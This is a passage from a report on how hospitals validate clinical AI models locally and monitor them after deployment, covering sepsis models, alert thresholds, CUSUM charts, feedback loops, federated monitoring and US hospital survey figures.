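| Beth Israel | NIH | 0.782 → 0.850 | 0.878 → 0.610 |
| NIH | Stanford | 0.727 → 0.809 | 0.835 → 0.739 |
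| NIH | Beth Israel | 0.645 → 0.883 | 0.835 → 0.691 |

Wu and colleagues report that performance fell by at most 0.18 at a new site, although their figures for the NIH model at Beth Israel imply a drop of 0.19 or 0.20. Retraining improved performance at the new site in all six cases, by 0.075 on average and by up to 0.23. The retrained models performed worse at their original site, by 0.176 on average.

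The losses differed greatly between models. The Stanford model dropped by only two or three points at the other hospitals, and a buyer there might reasonably have used it unchanged. The NIH model would have been close to useless at Beth Israel. The two models had almost the same results at their home hospitals, so nobody could have used those results to tell them apart.

The loss of performance at the original hospital depends partly on how the model was retrained. The team used only the new hospital's images, and mixing in some of the old ones would probably have preserved more of the earlier performance. This loss does not affect patients if each hospital keeps its own version, but someone then has to test every version. If the manufacturer instead sends one retrained version to every hospital, an improvement measured at one could conceal harm at another.

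### A local test, step by step

In the Mass General Brigham study, the hospitals validated Epic's new sepsis model locally before deciding whether to use it. Staff first matched each of the model's inputs to the right field in their own records. They trained the model on about 250,000 local encounters from early 2023 and excluded those patients from the later test. They also read 35 patient records to check that their computer queries were finding real sepsis cases.

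**Silent running.** From March to August 2024, the model scored every adult patient every 15 minutes, but clinicians could not see the scores. Duke and Michigan also use this stage. It tests the model on the live data feed, with its delays and missing values, without exposing patients to the model's mistakes. It also prevents clinicians' reactions to alerts from affecting the outcomes used to evaluate the model.

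Dutta and colleagues calculated how the model would perform at each possible alert threshold. At a threshold of 9, it would catch 82% of sepsis cases and flag 21% of all encounters, and 11% of the flagged encounters would be true cases. For patients admitted through the emergency department, the best-balanced threshold was 18, which would catch 69% of cases but flag more than a third of those patients.

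Borrowing a threshold from another hospital is risky. Catching 60% of cases took a threshold of 37 at Emory but 14 at Michigan, so Michigan would have missed many more cases at Emory's setting. Epic suggested 25 for initial evaluation, according to Tuttle and colleagues, and leaves the final choice to each organisation. If nobody finds a suitable threshold before launch, the users have to do it. *Who moved my scan?* (Raz, Inbar and colleagues, 2025) describes physicians who act as the AI's "QA testers" and find out in daily practice where the default settings produce too many alerts.

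**Recalibration.** If the predicted risks are too high or too low, the hospital or vendor can correct them without retraining the model. A common method fits two numbers, *a* and *b*, to local results and converts each predicted risk *p* into a corrected risk *p′*:

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'}=a+b\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Changing *a* moves all the risks up or down, and a *b* below 1 makes extreme predictions more moderate. Suppose that a model is well calibrated where 10% of patients have a condition, and a hospital where 2% have it wants to use it. If prevalence is the only difference, *b* stays at 1 and the odds of disease shrink by a constant factor:

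$$\frac{0.02/0.98}{0.10/0.90}\approx0.18$$

A patient with a predicted risk of 30% has odds of 0.43. The correction lowers the odds to 0.079, which is a risk of about 7%. A physician who saw the uncorrected figure might order treatment that the patient didn't need.

Recalibration needs far less data than retraining because it estimates only two numbers. But it does not change the AUC, so it could not have fixed Epic's first model at the hospital where the AUC was 0.54. It is also unnecessary when staff see only an alert and never a percentage, because choosing a new threshold has the same effect. At Mass General Brigham, a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk, and at every threshold fewer than half of the flagged patients had sepsis.

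**Subgroups.** An acceptable average can hide poor results for some patients. At Tufts, a threshold of 25 caught 67% of sepsis cases in patients over 69 but only 35% in those under 34. About a third of the older patients without sepsis set off an alert, compared with fewer than 1% of the younger ones. Results by sex and race were similar. The hospital could set different thresholds by age, but the estimate for the youngest group comes from 54 cases and has a margin of error of about 13 points.

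A hospital should set its minimum standards before it sees the results, or it may be tempted to accept whatever the model achieves. It also has to decide how much harm false alarms would do, which depends on how staff respond to an alert. At the threshold of 9, Mass General Brigham would have had nearly eight false alarms for each true case. If staff spend five minutes reviewing the patient's chart after each alert, finding one case takes about 45 minutes of staff time, which seems worthwhile. If they immediately start a course of antibiotics, nearly eight people would receive it unnecessarily for each true case. Dutta and colleagues found a net benefit only where false alarms did little harm.

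Running a model silently can't show how staff will respond, so a hospital still needs a limited live trial before a full launch. It should also test its alert settings. Many hospitals mute repeated alerts for several hours to spare their staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting, the hour-by-hour AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53. They think early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have come closer to the onset of sepsis.

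Besides any continuing surveillance, a hospital should repeat the test when the vendor changes the model or when the hospital's own laboratory, records system or patient population changes. Dutta and colleagues saw no drift, but they followed the model for less than six months.

### How many cases a test needs

A hospital can follow all of these steps and still learn little if few of its patients have the condition. If a model's true sensitivity is 0.80, a test with 50 cases has a 95% margin of error of about 11 percentage points. With 500 cases, the margin is about 3.5 points.

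Suppose the model catches 35 of a hospital's 50 cases, or 70%. The confidence interval runs from 57% to 83%, so the hospital can't rule out that the model performs as the vendor promised. If the model catches 350 of 500 cases, the interval runs from 66% to 74%, and the hospital can be confident that the model performs worse than promised.

A small hospital can take years to collect this many cases. Mass General Brigham's two smallest hospitals, which have the federal status of critical access hospitals, together had 102 sepsis cases in five and a half months under the broadest definition. If each had half of those cases, one hospital would need about four and a half years to reach 500. Under the SEP-1 definition, the two had only 19 cases in total, so one hospital would need more than two years to reach even 50, and the vendor would probably have released another version by then.

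False alarms are much easier to measure, since most patients don't have the condition. With 1,000 patients who don't have it and a specificity of 0.90, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points, and the two small hospitals had more than 11,000 encounters during the study. A small hospital can therefore find out within weeks whether a model will overwhelm its nurses with false alarms, but it may never learn from its own patients whether the model misses too many cases. It must rely on evidence from similar hospitals or pool its results with theirs to find that out.

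### Should local tests replace external validation?

Youssef and colleagues want every hospital to test a model on its own patients before use and then at regular intervals, which they call recurring local validation. In the version published in Nature Medicine, *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* (2023), they present it as a replacement for external validation, in which researchers test a model on data from somewhere other than where it was built.

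Youssef and colleagues argue that researchers usually choose external datasets because they are available, and that good results on one or two of them are weak evidence of how a model will perform at the next hospital. External studies also tend to report general statistics such as the AUC, whereas the benefit to patients depends on what local staff do with the output. Software companies already monitor and update their models continuously, and Youssef and colleagues want hospitals to do the same, starting with tests on past records and then a silent run.

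They anticipate the objection that a hospital without data could rely on results from a similar population. They reply that nobody has a validated measure of similarity, and that two hospitals with similar patients can have very different equipment and workflows. They would still want a pilot. This is a fair answer for a hospital that sees enough cases for a pilot, but it doesn't help one that would need years to collect them. For that hospital, a test at a roughly similar hospital is likely to be more informative than 20 local cases.

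Their suggestion that hospitals fine-tune the model on data from the silent run creates another problem, because the hospital then needs a different group of patients to test the model on. Mass General Brigham avoided this by training on 2023 patients and testing on 2024 patients. With 200,000 encounters in half a year, it had enough data to do both.

Local tests can also repeat a developer's mistake. If a hospital had dated the onset of sepsis to the first antibiotic order, as Epic did, the original model might have passed. Only a comparison of methods revealed the fault. A study of nine hospitals then linked poor performance to high rates of sepsis, a pattern that a single hospital could not have discovered by itself.

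*A roadmap to fair and trustworthy prediction model validation in healthcare (2023)* takes a position between the two. It treats external validation as generally necessary, but requires the data to represent the population in which the model will be used. On that view, a local test is the most relevant kind of external validation. This leaves open what evidence a hospital should have before it starts its own test, though several external studies would help it decide which model is worth testing.

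Some models do transfer well. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Duke's Sepsis Watch model at the emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system. Across four sites and 205,005 encounters, the AUC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960. This is strong evidence that a model from a rich academic centre can rank patients correctly at community hospitals. However, the setting was favourable, since the Boston results suggest that sepsis is easiest to predict in emergency departments. The study also used past records, so it cannot show whether staff at Summa would have acted on the alerts. Epic's index of general deterioration also came close to its advertised performance, with a pooled AUC of 0.79 in outside studies against 0.80 in Epic's own, but individual results ranged from 0.63, in a group of 500 patients with COVID-19, to 0.85.

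The evidence therefore supports a short local test for every model, to check the data feed, the threshold and the volume of alerts. It supports a longer test where earlier results vary widely or the inputs depend on what staff do. It does not show that models always fail when they move to a new hospital.

### Testing generative tools

A tool that writes text doesn't produce a single score that a hospital can set a threshold for, and two physicians may disagree about whether its output is correct. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) shows how much work a careful test requires. The paper evaluates Hyperscribe, which turns a recorded consultation into entries in the patient's chart. Several of the researchers work for Canvas Medical, the company that makes Hyperscribe.

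Twenty clinicians spent 919 hours over five months writing 1,646 marking schemes for 823 cases. Language models then used the schemes to grade about 57,000 notes from seven versions of the software, which cost roughly $25,000 in computing. The median score stayed between 83% and 84% through four versions, despite changes to the instructions and design, then rose to about 95% when the company switched to newer underlying language models. The largest improvement in this case came from a component made by other companies, and a hospital could easily miss such a change if the product's name and screens stayed the same.

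The study did not compare hospitals, and there is little direct evidence on how the performance of generative tools varies between them. Clinicians' feedback suggests that it is likely to vary. About 17% of their comments concerned notes that were too detailed or too compressed, and the right level of detail depended on the specialty, billing requirements and personal style. The tool also sometimes attributed one speaker's words to another, and once recorded the psychiatric history of a patient's father as the patient's own. A hospital where relatives often attend consultations would presumably see that error more often.

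Invented test cases are cheaper than recordings of real consultations, but clinicians recognised 86% of them as artificial, often because the speakers were too polished and never interrupted each other. A hospital therefore needs some recordings of its own consultations. Once it has the cases and marking schemes, it can reuse them to test each new version of the model, which cost Canvas about $3,600 each time. Sharing them between hospitals would save most of the clinicians' hours, if the hospitals agree on what a good note looks like.

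## How failures are detected after deployment

A local test covers a few months, so someone has to keep measuring to find out whether the model still works a year later. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment. They describe existing monitoring as often manual, sporadic and reactive.

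Patients are unlikely to notice when hospital AI fails. Duke University's *AI Safety in Health Systems* (2026) notes that patients and families are often the first to notice harm from medical care, but that hospital AI is largely invisible to them. A patient whose sepsis the software missed has no way of knowing that it should have issued an alert. The hospital, or someone acting for it, therefore has to look for failures.

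*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Stanford Health Care detects failures in AI systems after deployment. A monitoring plan specifies what to measure, when to review the results, who must act if they change and what that person should do. It covers whether the software is running properly, whether its predictions are still accurate and whether it still benefits patients and clinicians. An accurate model can stop being beneficial if, for instance, nurses no longer read its alerts.

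### What to record and what to track

To monitor a model, a hospital first needs to log each prediction's time, inputs, score, alert threshold and model version, along with whether staff saw a flag, what they did and what happened to the patient. If it doesn't log versions, it can't tell whether a jump in alerts came from an update or a change in the patients. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* also recommends recording the data and supporting software behind each release, because a change in how the software prepares the model's inputs can alter the result even if the model stays the same.

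Clinicians' reactions to the AI are harder to capture. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes hospital software that prompts clinicians to record whether they agree with the AI. They can also enter a corrected label, a reason for uncertainty, a warning about image quality and what they did next. The platform runs on the hospital's own computers and does not export patient data. In *Making AI Safety Routine*, Bhagavathula and Williams (2026) propose that every hospital keep a registry linking each model version to its clinical use and to patients' outcomes.

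A hospital can use the log to track the model's inputs, its outputs, clinicians' agreement with it, and outcomes. Inputs and outputs are available immediately. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, note that input monitoring works even when the outcome is hard to measure or arrives late. It is the quickest way to notice that a laboratory has changed its units or that a data feed has gone blank. But a shift in inputs does not prove that predictions have got worse. Predictions can also get worse with no shift in inputs if a new treatment changes what a given set of results means for a patient. Dolin and colleagues therefore want separate statistical tests for a change in the data and for a loss of performance.

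Patient outcomes are the most direct evidence of whether a model is failing, but they take time to occur and effort to establish. Feng and colleagues suggest using an earlier event as a warning. For example, a hospital whose model predicts 30-day survival could check how well the model predicts five-day survival, and investigate if that performance drops.

Monitoring AUC alone can miss a model whose risk estimates have become inaccurate. In *Beyond P-Values*, Chakraborty (2026) simulated a model over 12 months in which the condition it predicts gradually became more or less common. The AUC stayed at about 0.83, but the calibration error, the average gap between predicted and true risk, rose from 0.02 to 0.12 after the fourth month and had crossed the preset safety limit by month six. Chakraborty designed this toy example to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often such drift happens.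 A hospital that shows staff a percentage risk should still track calibration.

Nobody has a good estimate of how often deployed clinical models degrade. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study that found degradation in 91% of 128 model-dataset pairs. The pairs came from several fields, though, and the article warns against reading the figure as the share of pathology tools that will degrade.

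### Control charts and the cumulative sum

All of these measures vary by chance from week to week. Feng and colleagues take two terms from hospital quality control. Common-cause variation is the normal scatter, and special-cause variation comes from an unexpected change, such as a new treatment guideline. A control chart helps to separate them by plotting a statistic over time between two limits. For a proportion that is normally $\bar p$, measured on $n$ patients, the usual limits are

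$$\bar p\pm3\sqrt{\frac{\bar p(1-\bar p)}{n}}$$

Suppose a model normally flags 10% of a hospital's 1,000 weekly encounters. The control limits are 7.2% and 12.8%, so a week in which it flags 14% sets off an alarm. If nothing has changed, chance alone causes a false alarm about once in 370 weeks, but a hospital that charted all 115 inputs of the Bayesian Health sepsis flag would get one about every three weeks.

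This kind of chart judges each week separately, so it is good at catching large, sudden changes and slow to notice a small, lasting one. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up evidence from one patient to the next. Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020), in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, give the standard form:

$$C_t=\max(0,\;C_{t-1}+W_t)$$

$$W_t=\begin{cases}\log\dfrac{c_A}{c_0}&\text{after a failure}\\[2ex]\log\dfrac{1-c_A}{1-c_0}&\text{after a success}\end{cases}$$

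Here $c_0$ is the normal failure rate and $c_A$ is the smallest rate the hospital considers unacceptable. The alarm sounds when $C_t$ reaches a preset limit.

Suppose a hospital wants to know if a sepsis model that normally misses 20% of cases starts missing 30%. It can keep a running total, adding 0.405 for each missed case and subtracting 0.134 for each case caught. Scaled up and rounded, this means adding 3 points for a miss and subtracting 1 for a catch, with the total never going below zero. A miss, a catch and two more misses would take the total from 0 to 3, 2, 5 and then 8. *Debate*, an article on monitoring surgeons, explains that without the floor at zero, a long run of good results would push the total so low that it hid a later deterioration.

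The hospital still has to choose the limit. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* describes the choice in terms of average run length, the average number of cases before an alarm. The run length should be long when nothing is wrong and short when something is. With the 3-and-1 rule and five sepsis cases a month, the averages are as follows.

| Alarm at | False alarm, if sensitivity is still 80% | True alarm, if sensitivity has fallen to 70% |
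|---|---|---|
| 10 points | after 80 cases (16 months) | after 26 cases (5 months) |
| 15 points | after 228 cases (46 months) | after 47 cases (9 months) |
| 20 points | after 555 cases (9 years) | after 70 cases (14 months) |

Doubling the limit from 10 to 20 points makes false alarms about seven times rarer, but detection takes nearly three times as long. No setting in the table gives this hospital an alarm that is both prompt and trustworthy. With one model, a team might reasonably accept the lowest limit and investigate a false alarm every 16 months, but with 30 models it would have about two false alarms a month.

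Hubig and colleagues prefer to set the limit by simulation, because a few very long runs distort the averages. They simulate thousands of sequences in which performance is normal, record the highest total in each, and choose a limit that only, say, 5% of the sequences exceed. They tested this method on quality indicators in Bavarian hospitals, such as delays before hip-fracture surgery, not on AI. Their small, medium and large hospitals had 7, 42 and 105 relevant patients a year. When performance had deteriorated, most charts for small hospitals gave no signal all year.

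A hospital may also need to allow for differences between patients. In a risk-adjusted CUSUM, each patient has an expected probability $p_t$ of the event, and the chart tests whether the odds have changed by a factor $R$:

$$W_t=\begin{cases}\log\dfrac{R}{1-p_t+Rp_t}&\text{if the event happens}\\[2ex]\log\dfrac{1}{1-p_t+Rp_t}&\text{if it does not}\end{cases}$$

With $R=2$, an event adds 0.60 if the patient's expected risk was 10%, but only 0.29 if it was 50%. Because events in higher-risk patients count for less, a hospital doesn't set off alarms merely by admitting sicker people.

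### Investigating an alarm and stopping the model

An alarm shows only that something may be wrong, and it makes sense to start with the explanations that are quickest to check. Staff can find out within an hour whether a data feed has broken or the vendor has installed a new version. If neither has happened, Feng and colleagues suggest using a cause-and-effect diagram to group the remaining possibilities, which are changes in how common the condition is, in the inputs, or in the relation between inputs and outcome. A hospital can repair a faulty feed itself, but if that relation has changed, someone probably has to update the model.

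The investigation needs several kinds of knowledge. According to IHI, an organisation that works on health care quality, some health systems make a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional jointly responsible for each model. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) proposes that senior clinicians and safety teams interpret the signals, meeting weekly or monthly and also after an incident, a sudden shift or a software update. Their evidence would include accuracy figures, clusters of overrides by clinicians, IT support tickets and near misses. Vanderbilt University's *Human-Centered Design of an Artificial Intelligence Monitoring System* (2025), on the design of a monitoring dashboard, notes that responding is difficult in practice because the people who must do it work in different parts of the health system.

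Feng and colleagues propose a dedicated hospital unit that works across departments, and discuss how it should share the work with the vendor. A vendor can use data from many hospitals, but it would be judging its own product. A hospital working alone can choose the measures that matter to it, but has only its own data. They expect most hospitals to share the task with the vendor, with hospitals making local adjustments and the vendor making larger updates. They still want an independent body to carry out the monitoring procedure. Who has a legal duty to monitor is a separate question.

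*High Time for Pathology AI* recommends two kinds of threshold, one that triggers a warning and one that stops the model. Departments should suspend a model when safety is at risk, keep a plan for returning to the previous version, and retest before restarting if a change warrants it. They should investigate the cause of a failure before retraining, since retraining on data from a broken feed would build the fault into the model.

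The stop threshold should be well below the warning threshold, because switching off a model that has got worse can also hurt patients. Suppose 100 patients would deteriorate without an alert, and treatment saves half of the patients the model flags. At a sensitivity of 80% the alerts save 40 people, and at 70% they save 35. If the hospital switches the model off and has nothing to replace it, those 35 people are no longer saved. The decline justifies an investigation and perhaps a return to the old version, but stopping is right only if the alternative is better or if false alarms are doing serious harm.

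### Why outcomes mislead when the model changes care

The same example shows a deeper problem with measuring outcomes. Of the 100 patients who would deteriorate, the model flags 80 and treatment saves 40 of those. Only 60 patients deteriorate, and the model had flagged 40 of them. The hospital's records therefore show a sensitivity of 40 out of 60, or 67%, although the true figure is 80%. If $s$ is the true sensitivity and $e$ is the share of flagged patients whom treatment saves, the measured sensitivity is

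$$\frac{s(1-e)}{1-se}$$

If the staff became better at treating flagged patients and saved 60 of the 80, the measured figure would fall to 50%. If they ignored every alert, it would rise to 80%, the correct value. A CUSUM set to detect a drop from 80% to 70% would therefore raise an alarm at the hospital that saved those patients, but not at one that ignored its alerts.

A hospital could avoid this by comparing the measured figure only with its own earlier measurements, provided the staff's response stays the same. But suppose the model declines to a true sensitivity of 70%, the staff lose confidence in it, and they now save only 10 of the 70 flagged patients. Ninety patients then deteriorate, 60 of them flagged, so the measured sensitivity is still 67% even though the number who come to harm has risen by half.

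*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how a successful model can appear inaccurate because doctors act on its warnings. For example, when a model warns that a patient with sepsis will develop dangerously low blood pressure, doctors give fluids and a steroid. The patient's blood pressure holds up, and the model appears to have overestimated the risk. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* covers the opposite case, in which a model stays accurate after deployment but its use causes harm. If doctors withhold treatment from patients who are predicted to have little chance of survival, those patients die and their deaths confirm the prediction.

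The direction of the error depends on which outcome is measured. Antibiotics may prevent septic shock without changing whether the patient had sepsis, while the tests and drugs that an alert prompts can make a sepsis diagnosis more likely. A hospital needs to determine which applies before it trusts any chart of outcomes.

A hospital can also withhold the score from clinicians for a random selection of patients, so that alerts cannot affect what happens to them. Feng, Phillips and colleagues consider this the best approach statistically. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) explains that these patients can still receive every treatment. In the example above, however, an alert could have prevented 40 of every 100 cases of deterioration among them. A test that needed 109 cases would therefore include about 44 avoidable ones. It would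 also take 18 years if the hospital had five cases a month and withheld scores from a tenth of its patients.

*Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) argues that refusing to withhold alerts from a small group of patients can be less ethical than withholding them, because the harm to that group is limited while an undetected fault or a badly retrained model affects everyone. It proves, under simplifying assumptions, that this harm is generally worth accepting if drift and treatment effects occur. The argument is strongest where the benefit of the alerts is small or uncertain. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* raises the main objection, that once clinicians rely on a tool, withholding it gives some patients less than standard care. An ethics board seems unlikely to approve withholding a sepsis alert with good evidence of saving lives.

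**Watching only untreated patients.** *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022), from the University of California, San Francisco, and the FDA, describes a method meant to avoid withholding anything. Untreated patients are mostly those with low predicted risk, so the model's overall AUC or error rate among them is misleading. The method instead compares predicted with actual risk among untreated patients who had the same prediction. This works if treated and untreated patients with equal predictions are otherwise alike, or if the difference between them stays constant over time. It fails if, for example, doctors begin to distrust the model and rely more on signs that nobody records.

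In the simulations, clinicians' excessive trust in the model also delayed the alarm when the change mostly affected high-risk patients. Clinicians treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, which left few untreated high-risk patients to observe. With retraining, the median alarm came 80 observations later after a large shift, and after a small one the model often corrected itself before the chart reached its limit. On real surgical records, the method raised an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic for a locked model that predicts nausea after surgery, while a continually retrained version stayed well calibrated.

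**Statistical adjustment and outcome tracking.** Causal inference methods estimate what would have happened without the alert, without experimenting on patients. Feng, Phillips and colleagues warn that these methods depend on strong assumptions that must hold at every point in time. A hospital can also track how many patients deteriorate. This would have exposed the rise from 60 to 90, but a winter surge or a nursing shortage could cause the same rise even if the model worked perfectly. Tracking deterioration is still the most realistic safeguard for most hospitals, together with input charts and a record of how often staff respond to alerts.

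### When clinicians agree too easily

Agreement between clinicians and the model measures accuracy only if the clinicians judge for themselves, although it is easier to collect than outcomes because it is available immediately and takes only a click. If a model is right about 80% of scans and a radiologist, working independently, is right about 90%, they agree on 74%. If the radiologist accepts half of the model's answers without checking, agreement rises to 87%. If the model's accuracy then drops to 70%, agreement falls by eight points with the independent radiologist but by only four with the one who accepts half the answers unchecked. If that radiologist starts to accept 62% of answers unchecked, agreement does not fall at all.

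Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested a system that tracks agreement as well as inputs and outputs. Several of them work for Newton's Tree, which makes the system. They installed FAMOS at two UK National Health Service trusts and ran 898 stored chest X-rays through it at one and 564 at the other. Two commercial AI products analysed the images. FAMOS is federated, meaning each hospital processes its own images and sends only summary statistics to a central dashboard. Results appeared there in 20 seconds on average.

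The input monitor flagged 78 images at the first site as unusual, and about 90% of these had real problems, such as poor positioning or a medical device in view. The team derived the threshold from the 90th percentile of the same images, so the monitor was bound to flag somewhat under a tenth of them. The team did not report how many unflagged images had similar problems. The result is therefore better evidence that flagged images have real problems than that the monitor catches most bad images.

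To monitor outputs, the team used risk-adjusted CUSUM charts to look for a doubling or halving of the odds that a product would report each finding, allowing for age and sex. Three findings triggered alarms for one product, and one finding did for the other. Neither vendor updated its model during the study, so the cause was either the images or chance. Each chart had a 5% false alarm rate, and the team made no correction for running many of them. If each product reported 20 findings, with two charts per finding, there would be 80 charts and about four false alarms.

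Four readers at each of two sites accepted or rejected the AI's answers on 180 X-rays over ten sessions in three months. At the first site, experienced radiographers worked in dedicated sessions, and their agreement with the AI did not change. At the second, trainee radiologists did the reading around their clinical duties, and the fitted probability that they would accept the AI's answer rose from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the tenth.

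This could be automation bias among busy trainees, or justified trust, since they may have learned that the product was usually right. Luis and colleagues acknowledge that the study cannot distinguish the two because it had no independent diagnoses. The evidence for any change is also weak. None of the eight readers' individual charts crossed a control limit, and at the second site one reader drifted towards the AI while another drifted away from it.

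FAMOS kept its raw data for 30 days, and the team extracted the second site's data after that period had ended, so the input and output results for that site were lost. A hospital investigating a missed cancer six weeks later would have had the same problem.

FAMOS shows that two hospitals can run a shared monitor on unmodified commercial products. The study used stored images and did not test what staff would do after an alarm, so it does not show that the monitor catches a failing model in time to help patients.

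A hospital can get a more independent signal by asking some clinicians to record their judgement before they see the model's. Another option, proposed in Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026), is to check a brain-bleed detection tool against an ensemble of other models and warn the radiologist when confidence is low. This works without a diagnosis to compare against, but models trained on similar images may make the same errors.

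If software reports X-rays without a radiologist, the hospital cannot measure how often radiologists agree with it. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists re-read a random sample of the images the AI called normal. If they re-read 300 and find no mistakes, the hospital can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 1%. Random audits also work when clinicians are involved, and they are probably the best use of a small amount of expert time.

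### Pooling data from many hospitals

Even with perfect outcome data, most hospitals see few cases. The number needed to detect a fall in sensitivity from $p_0$ to $p_1$, with 80% power and a one-sided 5% error rate, is approximately

$$n=\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2$$

For a fall from 0.80 to 0.70, that is about 109 cases. A hospital with five cases a month would need 22 months to collect them, and 20 such hospitals together would need about five weeks. (A CUSUM checks after every case and would often sound sooner, in return for more false alarms.)

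Pooling works this well only if the model has got worse everywhere. If it has got worse at just one of the 20 hospitals, the pooled sensitivity drops only from 80% to 79.5%.

| What has happened | One affected hospital alone | All 20 pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity falls to 70% at every hospital | 109 cases, 22 months | 109 cases, 5 weeks |
| Sensitivity falls to 70% at one hospital | 109 cases, 22 months | about 40,000 cases, 33 years |

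A central body could test each hospital's figures separately, but the affected hospital would still need 22 months to produce enough cases. With 20 tests at the 5% level, there would also be a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if no hospital had a problem. Hospitals would also have to agree on what counts as a case, which is difficult for sepsis.

A hospital's own data are needed to find a local fault, but they are usually too sparse to reveal a moderate one quickly. A large fault, such as a broken data feed that cut sensitivity to 40%, would be apparent after about 10 cases, and a chart of the inputs might reveal it the same day. It is therefore sensible to require small hospitals to monitor their inputs, alert rates and responses. But making each one prove that sensitivity has not fallen by ten percentage points would create paperwork and do very little to improve safety.

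If a bad update lowers sensitivity everywhere, a body that sees all the data can find the fault about 20 times faster than a single hospital can (first row of the table). This supports central monitoring after sale, which premarket approval does not provide. The manufacturer or a shared registry could collect the data, but hospitals would have to record and send it.

### Monitoring a tool that writes text

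*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) proposes that developers of generative tools track drift and stability, while organisations using them check the safety of the clinical workflow. It describes complaints and serious incidents as unlikely to be sufficient on their own.

Shah and colleagues relied partly on users' comments to monitor Hyperscribe, the software that turns recorded consultations into chart entries. They analysed 107 comments over three months. The largest group, 39%, concerned failures to produce proper chart entries, such as a one-sentence treatment plan. Engineers changed the instructions to the language model, switched to a speech-recognition service better at telling speakers apart, and redesigned the recording controls. The share of comments reporting errors fell from 79% in September to 30% in December, while the share of positive comments rose from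 14% to 45%.

These changes fit the company's account that it listened and fixed the faults, and comments about misattributed speech almost disappeared after one release. But they do not show that errors became rarer, because the percentages describe the comments rather than the notes and could come from as few as 14 comments in September and 20 in December. The same trend would appear if users had grown tired of reporting faults or had stopped reading the notes closely.

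The technical figures are similarly limited because they track whether the software produced a note, without checking that the note is correct. In the company's experiments, 6.6% of attempts to write a note hit at least one error, mostly because the language model's output was in the wrong format. Automatic retries succeeded in nearly all of these cases, so 99.6% of attempts produced a note. That 99.6% would include a note that assigns a father's illness to the patient.

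A hospital may use several such tools for dozens of tasks. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) proposes monitoring the capabilities that tasks have in common. For example, if discharge letters and referral letters both depend on summarising records, worse summaries in one would be a warning about the other. Hospitals could compare results without sharing patient data or models if they logged their use of the tools in a standard way. The proposal leaves alarm thresholds and the frequency of checks for later work.

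Notes are more plentiful than sepsis cases, but few people are available to read them. By the formula above, a hospital would have to check about 390 notes to detect a rise in serious errors from 2% to 4%. Clinicians took a median of 18 minutes per case to write and check the marking schemes for Hyperscribe. If checking a note against its recording takes as long, the test would take about 117 hours of clinicians' time. The hospital would have to repeat it whenever the vendor changed the underlying language model.

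## Whether hospitals have the staff, money and information

The clinicians who would have to test and monitor models already have patients to see. Surveys give some idea of how many US hospitals test and monitor their models, and which ones don't.

### What hospitals say they do

Nong and colleagues (Health Affairs, 2025) analysed the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey of hospital information technology. About 65% of hospitals had predictive models connected to their electronic health records, and 61% of those had tested the models' accuracy on their own data, according to MedTech Dive. *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) reports that fewer than half had tested for bias.

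A federal analysis, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), adds the survey's 2024 round, which ran from April to September. It found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI, up from 66% a year earlier. Of those hospitals, 82% had tested at least a few of their models for accuracy, 74% had tested at least a few for bias, and 79% had evaluated or monitored at least a few after launch. Fewer had done so for most or all of their models, at 71% for accuracy, 57% for bias and 58% for evaluation or monitoring after launch.

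That cut-off probably explains why the two analyses' figures for 2023 seem to conflict. Chang and colleagues report that 80% of users tested at least a few models for accuracy that year and 63% tested most or all. Nong and colleagues seem to have used the stricter standard, since their figure of 61% is close to the 63%.

The table uses the stricter standard too. (The federal analysis doesn't label its breakdown by type of hospital, but the numbers only fit the "most or all" totals.)

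| Hospitals in 2024 | Use predictive AI | Users that tested most or all models for accuracy | For bias | Users that monitored most or all after launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71% | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| 400 beds or more | 96% | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Under 100 beds | 59% | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| Urban | 81% | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| Rural | 56% | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 86% | 76% | 62% | 62% |
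| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% | 38% |

Belonging to a system makes more difference to accuracy testing than size or location. The gap is 35 points between system and independent hospitals, but only 9 points between the largest and smallest. Nong and colleagues found that local testing was more common at hospitals with high operating margins and at those that had built their own models, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Rural hospitals and those serving deprived areas were less likely to use models at all.

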